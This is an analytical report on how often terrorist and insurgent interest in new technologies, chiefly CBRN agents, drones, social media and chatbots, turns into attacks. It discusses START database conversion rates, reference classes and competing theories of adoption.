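# How often terrorist interest in a new technology becomes operational use

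## What counts as interest, attempt and use

A violent non-state actor is a terrorist group, insurgent army, small cell or lone attacker that does not act as a state. Such actors discuss, announce and explore new technologies much more often than they use them effectively. The size of this gap matters to governments deciding which threats to prepare for and to people forecasting the misuse of artificial intelligence, because a warning about a new technology usually begins with evidence that someone dangerous wants it.

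Outcomes vary widely. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, but Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* found no sign that the releases harmed anyone. *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020) dates the first known use of a drone by the Islamic State, the jihadist group that once held much of Iraq and Syria, to mid-2014. The group first killed with a drone in October 2016, and its drone campaign had peaked by the spring of 2017, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

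The two groups look much alike in declared interest, meaning a public or recorded statement, discussion or plan showing that an actor wants a technology. They differ in operational use, meaning use in an actual attack or in running the group, rather than in planning or testing.

### The stages of adoption

A case can stop at any of six stages. The first is interest, followed by an attempt to buy, make or steal the technology, and then possession. The fourth stage is attempted use, whether or not it succeeds. The fifth is use that achieves its purpose. For example, a weapon injures the people the attacker targeted, or money reaches its intended recipient. The last is routine use, when the actor uses the technology as part of its normal practice.

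Operational use starts at attempted use, so it includes attacks that fail. Chatbots make the line harder to draw, because an attacker would use one for planning. A workable rule is to count a chatbot as operationally used when a plan made with it led to an attack, failed or not.

According to *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text, few terrorists have contemplated using biological weapons, fewer have made a serious effort to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them. In *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, Clark and Guarrieri (2021) model terrorist plots as moving through similar stages. At each stage, chance determines whether the plotter continues, gives up or is stopped by police.

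Other researchers use fewer steps. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, sort events involving CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials) into three levels: plot or pursuit, possession, and attack. The lowest level includes groups merely discussing the possibility. An actor that carries out an attack is presumed to have completed the lower levels. That presumption is usually safe, but it probably fails for Aum. On Bleek's reading, the cult probably never held a biological agent able to hurt anyone, but released what it had anyway. A coder following the rule would therefore record Aum as having reached possession when it most likely had not.

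### One record, several rates

The conversion rate is the share of cases at one stage that reach a later stage. It is not a single number, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 20 groups discuss a new weapon. Eight try to acquire it, five succeed, four attempt to use it, two achieve their purpose and one uses it routinely. The rate from interest to routine use is 1 in 20, or 5%, which is the product of the shares that survive each step (8/20 × 5/8 × 4/5 × 2/4 × 1/2). If the unit is plots instead of groups, the eight groups that went beyond talk account for 50 plots, of which 30 lead to an attempted attack and 20 to a successful one. But the one routine user is responsible for 36 of the plots, 26 of the attacks and 19 of the successes.

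| What is counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that showed interest and went on to attempt use | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Groups that tried to acquire the weapon and went on to attempt use | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Groups that possessed the weapon and went on to attempt use | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Plots that ended in an attempted attack | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| The same, leaving out the busiest group | 4 of 14 | 29% |
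| Attempted attacks that achieved their purpose | 20 of 30 | 67% |

Every line describes the same history. The 20% is the relevant figure for a detective who has just heard of a group talking about the weapon, and the 80% for one who has found the weapon in a group's garage. The 60% would mislead both, because most of it comes from a single organisation that had already mastered the weapon.

The same thing happens in real data. Ackerman and colleagues counted 88 CBRN events in the United States between 1990 and 2013: 47 attacks, six cases of possession without an attack, and 35 plots or failed attempts to acquire. Attacks were therefore 53% of all events, and 89% of the events in which the actor had obtained an agent. The team works at START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. A later START dataset, which runs to 2024, lists 125 American events, of which 49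 (39%) were attacks (Binder 2025, in *Foundational Datasets*). It covers eleven more years, uses a revised coding scheme and includes older cases that the researchers had missed, and it has 37 more events but only two more attacks.

Whether a study counts groups or events matters as much. China has 24 events in the later dataset, 23 of them attacks, but 22 of the 24 come from one group in 1998, so the high share of attacks doesn't show that nearly every plotter there follows through. Counting groups is also ambiguous when one group tries several technologies. Aum killed people with the nerve agent sarin, harmed nobody with its biological agents, and crashed a remote-controlled helicopter that it had meant to use for spraying. It could be counted as one group with a success, or as three technologies with one success among them.

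### What the record misses

Researchers can count only what somebody noticed and made public, and people notice attacks far more readily than conversations. START works entirely from open sources. Binder lists 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Binder also thinks it is possible, though not demonstrated, that many people who carried out ordinary attacks had first looked into CBRN and dropped it. If so, more people were interested than the records show, and the published rates at which interest becomes use are too high.

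Two rows of Binder's table suggest how strong this effect can be. All 22 events involving anti-abortion extremists are attacks, compared with two of the 22 involving right-wing extremists. (Binder labels the column of percentages "success", but it gives the share of events that reached an attack or attempted attack, whether or not anyone was hurt.) It is hard to believe that no anti-abortion plotter ever abandoned a plan. START's companion database of individuals holds only two people with that motive, against 56 from the right wing, which suggests that the difference comes from how many plotters were arrested. An attack leaves evidence even when the police catch nobody, but a plan that goes nowhere usually comes to light through an arrest, so where arrests are few, the record will consist almost wholly of attacks.

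The database also covers some countries and years better than others. About 35% of the people in it operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. Cases often become public some time after they happen, so START's researchers look for older cases at each update. The database will tend to undercount cases from recent years.

Police work can also add cases. An undercover officer posing as a supplier may draw a suspect into a plan that would otherwise have remained talk. Coders then record the case as an attempt to acquire a weapon, or sometimes as an attempted attack, even though no real weapon was within reach. Police stop nearly all such plots, so counting them lowers the share of plots that end in harm. Coders working from press reports can rarely tell whether the suspect would eventually have found a real supplier.

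Propaganda can also mislead, because armed groups gain from looking more capable than they are. In January 2017 the Islamic State released a video of nearly a dozen real munition drops from drones, but the group chose the clips, and nobody outside it knows how many misses it left out. The gap between talk and action is wider among supporters. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke followed discussions on an Islamic State chat server and found that serious talk about using AI in attacks was more common than demonstrations of skill.

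Successful quiet use, by contrast, makes the count too low. A drone strike leaves wreckage and witnesses, but a money transfer or a machine-translated pamphlet may leave nothing that an outsider would recognise. Broekaert and Clarke observed that supporters who translated texts with chatbots often did not mention it. They argue that the small number of documented plots involving chatbots reflects the limits of what researchers can see, and does not show that such plots are absent. This is a fair caution against reading too much into a low count, but it does not support a high one, because hidden cases could explain away any small number. Somebody would have to find those cases, for instance in seized devices or company logs, before an estimate could include them.

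No single correction works for every technology. Chemical weapons use is easier to see than private interest in them, so recorded conversion rates are probably too high. For finance and chatbots, recorded rates may well be too low, because the talk is public and the use is hidden.

The conversion rate also depends on when counting stops. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues object to scoring early attempts as failures. In their account, an armed group's first efforts with a new technology underperform, the commercial product improves while the group learns, and a breakthrough follows. Governments and companies then develop countermeasures, and the group adapts to them. Drones fit this pattern well. A count that ended when Aum's helicopter crashed in 1994 would have given a conversion rate of zero, which would have been wrong for the next quarter-century. But the main examples, drones and social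 media, are technologies that armed groups did eventually master. The pattern gives no way to tell, at the time, whether a failure is early or final. Aum's biological programme failed in the same years as its helicopter, and Binder still describes sophisticated biological work by non-state actors as extremely uncommon.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. There is no base rate until someone has chosen that set.

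The base rate for a five-person cell in a European city that has been discussing a chemical attack depends on which groups it is compared with. Comparing it with every violent non-state actor that ever showed such interest would probably make it look more dangerous than it is, because that class includes insurgents. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's data, or 43%, took place amid an active insurgency, and insurgent armies often have more resources and a steadier place to work than terrorist groups do. Binder complains that researchers have lumped the two together for decades, to no one's benefit. Excluding insurgents gives a fairer comparison but a smaller sample. If the class is narrowed further, to small cells, then to European ones, then to those with the same ideology, a single arrest or attack soon changes the rate by tens of percentage points. There is no rule for where to stop,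 so an honest estimate uses more than one class and gives the range.

Past cases may also stop being comparable to future ones. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, count over 200 uses of CBRN agents by terrorists, most of them with few casualties, but warn that past trends may be a poor guide, partly because new technologies could make acquisition easier. Rassler (2025) describes terrorist use of drones as long periods of relative stability interrupted by bursts of rapid innovation. A base rate from a stable period would have stopped being accurate when the next burst began.

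Forecasters of AI misuse depend on base rates because AI misuse has so short a history of its own. They can more directly measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as the internet. To turn uplift into an estimate of risk, they also need the chance of success without AI, since doubling a one-in-ten chance adds far more risk than doubling a one-in-ten-thousand chance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help, then adds the effect of AI. The baseline rests on historical frequencies, drawn either from aggregate statistics or from case studies generalised to a wider population. Generalising from case studies requires choosing a reference class, and it is often the only option for weapons that hardly anyone has used.

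The baseline also has to be split. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the attempt rate from the success rate, because AI planning advice may bring in people who lacked training or an organisation, and may also improve the plans of people who were going to attack anyway. Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers make 50 attempts a year and 10% succeed, giving five successes. AI raises these attackers' success rate to 15%, giving an average of 7.5 successes a year. It also draws in newcomers who make another 50 attempts and succeed 5% of the time, adding 2.5. The total is now ten successes in 100 attempts, so the number of successful attacks has doubled while the conversion rate is still 10%.

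### What each kind of evidence can measure

Counts of CBRN plots give the share of recorded plots that became attacks, over three decades and many kinds of actor, but they often miss interest that never became a plot. Case histories of weapons programmes show at what stage an effort stalled and what it had cost by then, for the handful of groups that tried hardest. Field records of drones show how groups moved from first use to routine use, but only for groups that got that far. Financial records show how much cryptocurrency passed through accounts that investigators have tied to a group, but they don't cover other accounts. Court cases involving 3D-printed guns are most informative about possession and the defendant's intent. Reports of AI use by plotters establish that particular people consulted a chatbot, but don't provide a reliable count of those who did so and went no further. Controlled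 tests measure uplift on a set task, among volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone. Past forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism can be checked against what happened, so they show how far expert judgement tends to err, and in which direction. Current forecasts of AI misuse cannot be checked yet, so they show only what forecasters believe and sometimes how much weight they gave to the historical record.

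## Theories of why armed groups adopt or drop a technology

A base rate shows how often interest became use, but not why some efforts got that far and others stopped. Some researchers look for the explanation in the people and organisations involved, others in the technology itself. They disagree most sharply about whether a failed first attempt is a stage on the way to use or a sign that the group will never get there.

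### Skill that instructions do not convey

*Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (Jackson, 2001) borrowed a framework from research on how companies adopt new technology. In 2005, a team led by Brian Jackson at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Aptitude for Destruction*, a study of how terrorist groups learn. It separates explicit knowledge, which a group can acquire by obtaining a document or device, from tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice or from a teacher and cannot be fully conveyed in writing. Most activities need both, and finding a manual is usually easier than learning the skill.

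The team's main example is the mortar programme of the Provisional IRA, the republican group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland. The group reportedly began with military reference books. Its early mortars threw shells into residential areas, often failed to explode on target, and killed some of the members firing them. Its engineers studied the failures and kept changing the designs. The group eventually used mortars to attack Downing Street and Heathrow airport, and to kill nine officers at a police station in Newry. It could learn this way because it lasted for decades and had enough members to withstand the losses.

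A group can also lose skill that exists only in people's heads. Broekaert and Clarke write that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became more lethal through trial and error, then deteriorated towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because the group had lost so many skilled engineers. The group presumably still had its written instructions, but it was besieged and would have been short of many things besides engineers, so the decline is at best suggestive evidence that lost skill was the cause.

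The political scientist Michael Kenney makes a similar distinction between the Greek terms *techne*, abstract technical knowledge, and *métis*, practical know-how. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney argues that online material spreads a good deal of *techne* but very little *métis*. He also wrote about the distinction in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), for the National Institute of Justice, after five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain that included interviews with militants, police and intelligence analysts.

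Kenney argues that practical knowledge is local. Two of the men whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001 had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled to rent a flat in California or learn to fly. Their replacements had lived in Germany for years. Practice also exposes plotters to the police. Some trainers let students fire weapons only on the last day of a course, which protects the camp but leaves the students with almost no experience. A small cell in a well-policed city may therefore never get the practice that the IRA got.

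Kenney compares two groups of bombers in Britain to argue that education does not make a good terrorist. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were better educated than the men who bombed London's transport system in 2005, killing 56 people, including themselves. But two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of local know-how and formal training.

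### Whether the organisation can change

Few groups took up suicide bombing, and skill with weapons doesn't explain why. The hardware is cheap (an often-quoted estimate is $150), and the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut made the method famous. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) explains the pattern with adoption capacity theory, which holds that a group needs money and the ability to reorganise to adopt an innovation. Suicide bombing takes little money but a great deal of reorganisation, since the group must recruit people for a single mission, change its training and accept the loss of members. Established groups are often good at improving what they already do but find disruptive change harder, because their members' standing depends on the old methods.

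Links between groups can make up for some of this. Before the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, al-Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, despite deep religious differences. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, apparently learned from Hezbollah too, after Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon in 1992. Horowitz calls conclusions from that episode tentative because first-hand evidence is lacking.

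Horowitz then tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person, whether or not they had used suicide bombing. In his statistical model, a religiously motivated group had a 50–60% probability of adopting the tactic in its first five years, falling to 27% by year fifteen and less than 1% by year fifty-one. The probability for other groups never exceeded 7.5%. Groups with strong links to al-Qaeda were more likely to adopt the tactic. Nationalist groups were no more likely to do so than others, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing.

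Gilli and Gilli's *The spread of military innovations* (2014) reanalysed the case and found that it does not support the theory. Their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) explains a serious problem with the age data. The original study calculated every group's age as of 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year has an age of 23. The variable therefore measures when a group began. Of the 41 adopters, 18 began after 11 September 2001, when suicide attacks were already common and some groups may have formed with the intention of using them.

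Gilli and Gilli also object that the study treats every group as interested in suicide bombing, and so counts a group that never wanted to use it as one that could not. When they added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group faced, group age fell short of the usual 5% significance threshold in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, which counts of armoured vehicles do not describe. That is a fair criticism of the new measure, which Gilli and Gilli concede is imperfect, but it does not justify assuming that every group was interested.

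The steep decline with age therefore can't be used as a probability. The overall share of groups that adopted the tactic, 41 of 233 (18%), is more useful. The 233 include an unknown number of groups with no interest in the tactic, so the share of interested groups that adopted it was presumably higher. *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (Cragin, Chalk and colleagues, 2007) also supports the argument about links, describing exchanges of technology and knowledge among 11 groups in the southern Philippines, the Palestinian territories and Colombia.

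### Cheap, portable and already on sale

Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* focuses on the technology itself. According to a review from Air University Press, it describes the technologies that matter for terrorists as accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and no longer cutting-edge. Cronin's main examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She distinguishes open technological revolutions, in which the public can easily get the new technology, from closed ones, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access. A review in Small Wars Journal places nuclear weapons in a closed revolution. The theory predicts that groups will mostly use technologies that have already spread through ordinary commerce.

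The vast majority of 1,291 reported dynamite bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to War on the Rocks' account of the book. This is consistent with supply driving use but doesn't prove it, because factories probably stood near the mines and industrial towns where many of the bombers and their targets were anyway.

A list of traits can rule out some technologies but cannot identify which of the rest armed groups will adopt, since many cheap, portable products never become weapons. Broekaert and Clarke apply Cronin's framework to the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, in which the attacker used smart glasses to survey the area beforehand. The glasses fit the list well, but the attack itself was a vehicle ramming, a method terrorists had used many times before.

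The terrorism scholar Adam Dolnik, in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), and Bruce Hoffman, in *Inside Terrorism*, discuss the argument that most terrorist groups are conservative about methods, however radical their politics. On this view, these groups prefer guns and bombs that have worked before, and they copy more than they invent. The Max Planck Research Group (2016) notes that much of the literature on terrorist innovation has been an argument about whether terrorists are innovative at all.

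Armed groups have practical reasons to be cautious about new technology. Their members are rarely elite scientists or engineers, as CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out, and experiments make intelligence services more likely to find the group. A botched attack can also damage a group's reputation or lose it public support, according to RAND. The theory of terrorist conservatism predicts that most interest in new weapons will not lead to their use and that plotters will return to familiar methods. Consistent with this theory, the plotters in some of the abandoned CBRN plots that Binder recorded switched to conventional weapons.

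Some armed groups adopt technology early. CREST's *Emerging Tech and Terrorism* cites the American white supremacist Louis Beam, whose followers were using computers in 1984, when fewer than one in ten Americans owned one. CREST accepts that many groups adopt technology in the middle of the curve or late, but warns that analysts who expect this of every group will miss the early adopters. Armed groups' conservatism about technology is therefore a better predictor of how much interest will fade than of which groups will adopt early.

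### The four-phase adoption curve

The four-phase curve, in which a group fails at first, iterates, breaks through and then competes with defenders, appears to come from *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019), a study funded by Canada's Department of National Defence. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, including Colin Clarke, adapted it, with acknowledgement, into a shorter and better-known article published in February 2020. In the earlier *Terrorists Are Going to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gartenstein-Ross had already argued, without describing phases, that terrorists look for ways to adapt a consumer technology as it becomes widely available. He also admitted there that he had dismissed early concerns about drones.

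The authors' account of social media shows how the phases work:

1. **Early adoption.** Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher and commander in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, posted sermons on YouTube. They inspired plots, but Awlaki did not coordinate with the people they inspired, apart from those he could direct in person.
2. **Iteration.** Platforms gained hundreds of millions of users and encrypted messaging spread. The Islamic State began to guide attackers abroad by message. Police arrested nearly all the recruits of Junaid Hussain, its first well-known online handler.
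3. **Breakthrough.** Later handlers kept their conversations secret more successfully. In March 2016 a team in contact with a planner in Syria killed more than 30 people in Brussels.
4. **Competition.** Companies began using AI to find and remove the group's material, and its reach shrank.

In the second phase, companies do much of the work by improving their products for ordinary customers, and armed groups benefit too. The 2019 study therefore limits the curve to consumer technology, a restriction that is easy to forget when people apply the curve to weapons in general.

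Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues say that the curve is not deterministic, since some groups never succeed and others have a stunning first success followed by disappointments. This makes the curve hard to refute, because nearly any history is compatible with it. They forecast that armed groups would work AI into all aspects of their operations, but doubted that the obstacles to using cryptocurrency would entirely disappear within five years.

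A group's early efforts have been compared to a start-up releasing an imperfect product to learn from its customers. Broekaert and Clarke accept the comparison up to a point, but note that companies want profit and terrorists want political results. Another difference is that a company can usually release a second version, whereas a plotter whose first attack fails is often dead or in prison.

### Early failure as lesson or barrier

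The IRA's mortars fit both the curve and the tacit-knowledge account. They failed at first but became dangerous as the group improved them through its own practice. Jackson's team at RAND does not regard the tacit-knowledge barrier as permanent, since it describes several groups that overcame it. Kenney is more doubtful that plotters can overcome it, because the practice they need also exposes them.

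The accounts differ over where improvement comes from. If it comes mostly from manufacturers, any group that buys the newer model should benefit. If it comes from practice or a teacher, it stays with the people who learned.

Comparing new and experienced groups would help distinguish the curve from the tacit-knowledge explanation. If a group with no experience does about as well with the current model as a practised group, the product must account for most of the performance, as the curve implies. If each new group instead goes through its own run of failures, and an experienced group gets worse after losing its specialists even as the product on sale improves, then tacit knowledge is the constraint. The decline of the Islamic State's vehicle bombs at Mosul resembles this second pattern, but it doesn't test the curve because the bombs were built in workshops, with no manufacturer improving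 them.

No commercial market drives the curve for a weapon that nobody sells, such as a nerve agent, so the sequence of attempts by different groups matters instead. If unconnected groups keep stalling at the same stage over several decades, the barrier is lasting. If later groups get further than earlier ones with similar people and resources, knowledge must be spreading. A single failure, such as Aum Shinrikyo's with biological agents, cannot show which is the case.

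Lone attackers seldom get a second attempt, so they have little chance to learn from failure. Other people may read about what went wrong, but if Kenney is right, they will gain only part of the skill that way. The curve therefore seems most plausible for lasting organisations using commercial products, and least plausible for isolated individuals trying to make a weapon.

### Theories built on successes

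Most of this work began with groups or technologies already known for success. The RAND team chose five groups with a reputation for innovation and acknowledged in a footnote that it did not examine poor learners in detail, though one of the five, Aum, also had conspicuous failures. The adoption curve and Cronin's theory are also based on technologies that armed groups adopted successfully. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) presents a more recent model that combines factors inside a group with outside enablers, and its main case is drones.

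Studying only groups that eventually succeeded can produce the pattern the theory explains. Suppose 20 groups try a new device, all do badly at first, and three eventually master it. A researcher who studies only those three will find that a breakthrough always followed early failure, although this happened in only 15% of the 20 groups.

Horowitz avoided part of the problem by including groups that never adopted suicide bombing, and criticised Pape for looking only at adopters. But suicide bombing spread widely, so we can learn little from his study about innovations that nearly every group dropped. His sample also excludes groups that attacked only once or killed nobody, which removes many small cells. A fairer test would start with every recorded case of interest in a technology, whether or not it led to use.

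None of these theorists made predictions about all three kinds of technology in the table below, so several entries apply their arguments to cases they did not discuss.

| Theory | Weapon that must be made | Product that can be bought | General-purpose tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (RAND, Kenney) | Rare, and limited to groups with a teacher or a safe place to practise | Easy to possess, but effective use takes practice | Quick uptake for writing and translation, little gain in hands-on skill |
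| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Rare without money, a flexible organisation or help from another group | Common where it suits existing routines, slower where it disrupts them | Fast and wide, because it costs little and changes little |
| Off-the-shelf account (Cronin) | Rare while access stays restricted | Common once cheap, simple and ordinary | Common for the same reasons |
| Terrorist conservatism (Dolnik) | Very rare, with most plotters returning to guns and bombs | Late, after others have proved it | Mostly in support of familiar attacks |
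| Four-phase curve (Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues) | No clear prediction, since no company is improving it | Early failure, then a sharp rise, then countermeasures | The same sequence, as companies improve the tool |

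## Counts of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots

Nobody has a complete list of the groups and individuals who have taken an interest in a new weapon. For CBRN weapons, START's event database comes closest, because it includes plots that never led to an attack as well as attacks. The January 2025 edition, which Binder describes, contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, a conversion rate of 48%.

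That figure is surprisingly high for weapons that armed groups rarely use. The way events get onto the list probably explains much of it.

### How START builds the database

START's researchers built the database, first called POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state actors), because they were unhappy with the existing collections. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, most of those collections treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check that an event had really happened. Gathering the first set of data took about five years.

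The researchers use only public material and do not interview investigators, so their counts miss any interest that left no public trace. They include an event only if it was deliberate, involved actual, planned or threatened violence, and was the work of someone acting independently of a state, normally for ideological reasons. The lowest category, the "proto-plot", covers cases in which the sources contain no evidence of an actual plot but mention something that might lead to one, such as the discovery of a chemical weapons manual or news that a group has hired a scientist with relevant training.

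Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman (2016) explain in *From Factors to Actors* how START also grades the evidence for each event. Coders score each source for competence and objectivity, set aside those that fail, and count the independent sources that remain. An event with a single source gets the lowest credibility grade. The top grade requires three independent sources, or two with opposing biases. Just over half of the events had the top grade in 2016, and analysts who want only well-supported cases can exclude the rest.

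Breiger and colleagues counted 534 events in the POICN database through 2015. Three years later, *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) reported 517 events through 2017, so START must have removed or merged some of the earlier entries.

START's count of ideologically motivated events leaves out purely criminal poisonings, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012, though it keeps 43 events that may have been criminal but showed some sign of ideology. A separate prototype database of criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, has 71 entries, of which 48 (68%) were attacks or attempted attacks. These killed at least 64 people. START also keeps a database of individuals, including criminals, going back to 1932. In it, 12 people acting alone carried out plots that killed five or more people, with 203 deaths in total. All 12 had a criminal motive, and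 Binder's team thinks only one had an advanced education. An estimate of what a lone poisoner can do would therefore be too low if it used only the ideological cases.

### From recorded event to attack

Chemical agents feature in 76.9% of the 593 events and 83.5% of the 284 attacks, so about 237 of 456 chemical events (52%) were attacks. For biological agents, 28 of roughly 132 events (21%) were attacks. Both sets include the 51 events in which plotters explored both kinds of agent.

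The 21% figure for biological events is not a valid estimate of how often interest in a contagious disease becomes an attack. About half of the events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not multiply or spread from person to person. Binder does not give a separate conversion rate for living organisms, but every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin.

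Radiological material appears in about 57 events. Binder puts radiological attacks at 1.7% "of all events", but the passage is about attacks only, so the figure may be a share of attacks instead. There were about ten radiological attacks if it is a share of all events and about five if it is a share of attacks, which gives a conversion rate of 18% or 9%. The last radiological attack was in 2009. A further 3% of events, about 18, involved attempts to acquire nuclear materials.

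An attack may not harm anyone, so the casualty figures matter too. Of the 284 attacks, 159 appear to have injured someone through the agent itself, and 65 are known to have killed someone. The report gives the share of fatal attacks as 31.3%, but 65 of 284 is 23%, and the counts are safer to use. The number of deaths is unknown for 28 attacks.

The agents killed at least 546 people over the 35 years, or about 16 recorded deaths a year worldwide, and injured at least 5,845. Binder expects the true totals to be higher because of gaps in the data. Even so, Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, concluded that no non-state actor had ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction. They counted only attacks that cause more harm than all but the largest conventional ones.

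### If most interest goes unrecorded

The 48% is a share of recorded events. If there were also nine undetected plots for every event on START's list, and none of them led to an attack, the 284 attacks would come from 5,930 cases instead of 593, and the rate would fall to about 5%.

| Outcome | Recorded cases | Share of recorded cases | Share with nine unseen cases for each recorded one |
|---|---|---|---|
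| Attack or attempted attack, any agent | 284 of 593 | 48% | 4.8% |
| The same, chemical events | about 237 of 456 | 52% | 5.2% |
| The same, biological events | 28 of about 132 | 21% | 2.1% |
| Attack that appears to have injured someone | 159 of 593 | 27% | 2.7% |
| Attack known to have killed someone | 65 of 593 | 11% | 1.1% |

The figure of nine unseen cases for each recorded one is arbitrary. With one unseen case the overall rate would be 24%, and with 99 it would be about 0.5%. The database does not show which figure is closest. The calculation also assumes that no attack went unnoticed, which is probably not quite true, since a poisoning can be mistaken for an accident or an illness. But it would take a great many missed attacks to offset the effect on the rate of even a modest number of missed conversations.

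Two of the 22 right-wing events (9%) were attacks, which gives a rough check on the overall rate of 48%. The police seem to have caught an unusually large number of right-wing plotters, so these plots are less likely to have stayed hidden, and 9% may be closer to the rate that a fuller record would show for everyone. For the overall rate to fall to 9%, there would have to be about four unrecorded cases without an attack for each recorded case. This evidence is weak because, with only 22 events, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 1% to 29%. Right-wing plotters may also differ from others in skill or seriousness, and an undercover officer may have supplied the opportunity in some of the 22 cases.

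However, attacks make up 45 of the 60 events with no known ideology (75%), presumably because plans, unlike attacks, don't get reported when they are anonymous. Leaving out these 60 events lowers the overall share of attacks to 45%.

### The 2019 edition

*Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) reports 224 uses among the 517 events in the 2019 edition, a rate of 43%. The rate in the 2025 edition was five points higher. Between the two editions, START added a net 76 events, including a net 60 attacks (79%).

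The five-point difference between the two counts is about what changes in record-keeping might produce, so it does not show that plotters had become better at following through. The counts may not measure quite the same thing, since the later one explicitly includes attempted attacks and the earlier one is described simply as "uses". START's revised coding also affects the comparison, and some of the new entries describe older events, because the search for missed cases went back to January 2000. The difference also gives a rough idea of how precise any single edition's rate can be.

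Chemical events rose from 400 to about 456 between the editions, and biological events from 107 to about 132. Radiological and nuclear events hardly changed.

### A few groups and a few wars

Ideological CBRN events increased rapidly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000, with exceptions, notably 2005 and 2014 to 2017. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind. Some recent cases have probably not come to light yet, but that can't explain the whole decline, because researchers have had two decades to find the missing cases from the early 2000s.

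The number of attacks rises and falls much more sharply than the number of plots that stopped short of an attack. Apart from the poisonings that China attributed to one group in 1998, Binder identifies three surges in attacks: by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and by its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. Afghanistan had nine of the 12 attacks recorded worldwide in 2010. Since 2021, every recorded attack has taken place in Ukraine or Russia.

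Removing the 22 Chinese events from 1998 lowers the overall conversion rate only from 48% to 46%. The concentration matters more for the question of what the rate describes. Seen country by country, the rates are very different:

| Country | Events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Iraq | 52 | 42 | 81% |
| Afghanistan | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| Japan | 40 | 27 | 68% |
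| United States | 125 | 49 | 39% |
| Russia | 50 | 13 | 26% |

The United Kingdom had 31 events but is not among the ten countries with the most attacks, so at most nine of those events (29%) were attacks.

The high rates in Cambodia, Iraq and Afghanistan may reflect insurgents' advantages, or a lack of the arrests that reveal failed plans. Both probably contribute, but the counts can't separate their effects. Russia doesn't fit this pattern well, since some of its attacks also took place amid an insurgency, yet its rate is the lowest in the table.

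Binder thinks the link between insurgency and chemical weapons could become a larger threat, especially if groups come to believe that recent use gave them a military advantage. Insurgents have shown very little interest in biological or radiological weapons, and that interest has tended to be exploratory.

### Plotters who stopped or were stopped

That leaves 309 events without an attack. Their number rose fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005 and then dropped sharply. It rose again from 2008 to 2012 and from 2015 to 2020, when the Islamic State was expanding its operations abroad. That last period includes 36 known plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities broke up. Such plots rose and fell one to two years after the group's attacks rose and collapsed, and Binder suggests that these swings reflect stepped-up enforcement.

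Police work affects the share of recorded plots that become attacks. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, which used the same database, found that successful interdictions often came from searches and surveillance, though in other cases the reason was unknown. If the police had caught fewer plotters, more of the recorded plots might have become attacks, but some would never have been discovered, so the published rate could have been higher or lower.

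Of the 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, 12 (37.5%) led to a conventional plot. The plotters in the other 20 may have given up violence or gone on to something that nobody connected with the earlier plan. In 2016 a couple in Britain planned an attack with the toxin ricin and then turned to a bomb.

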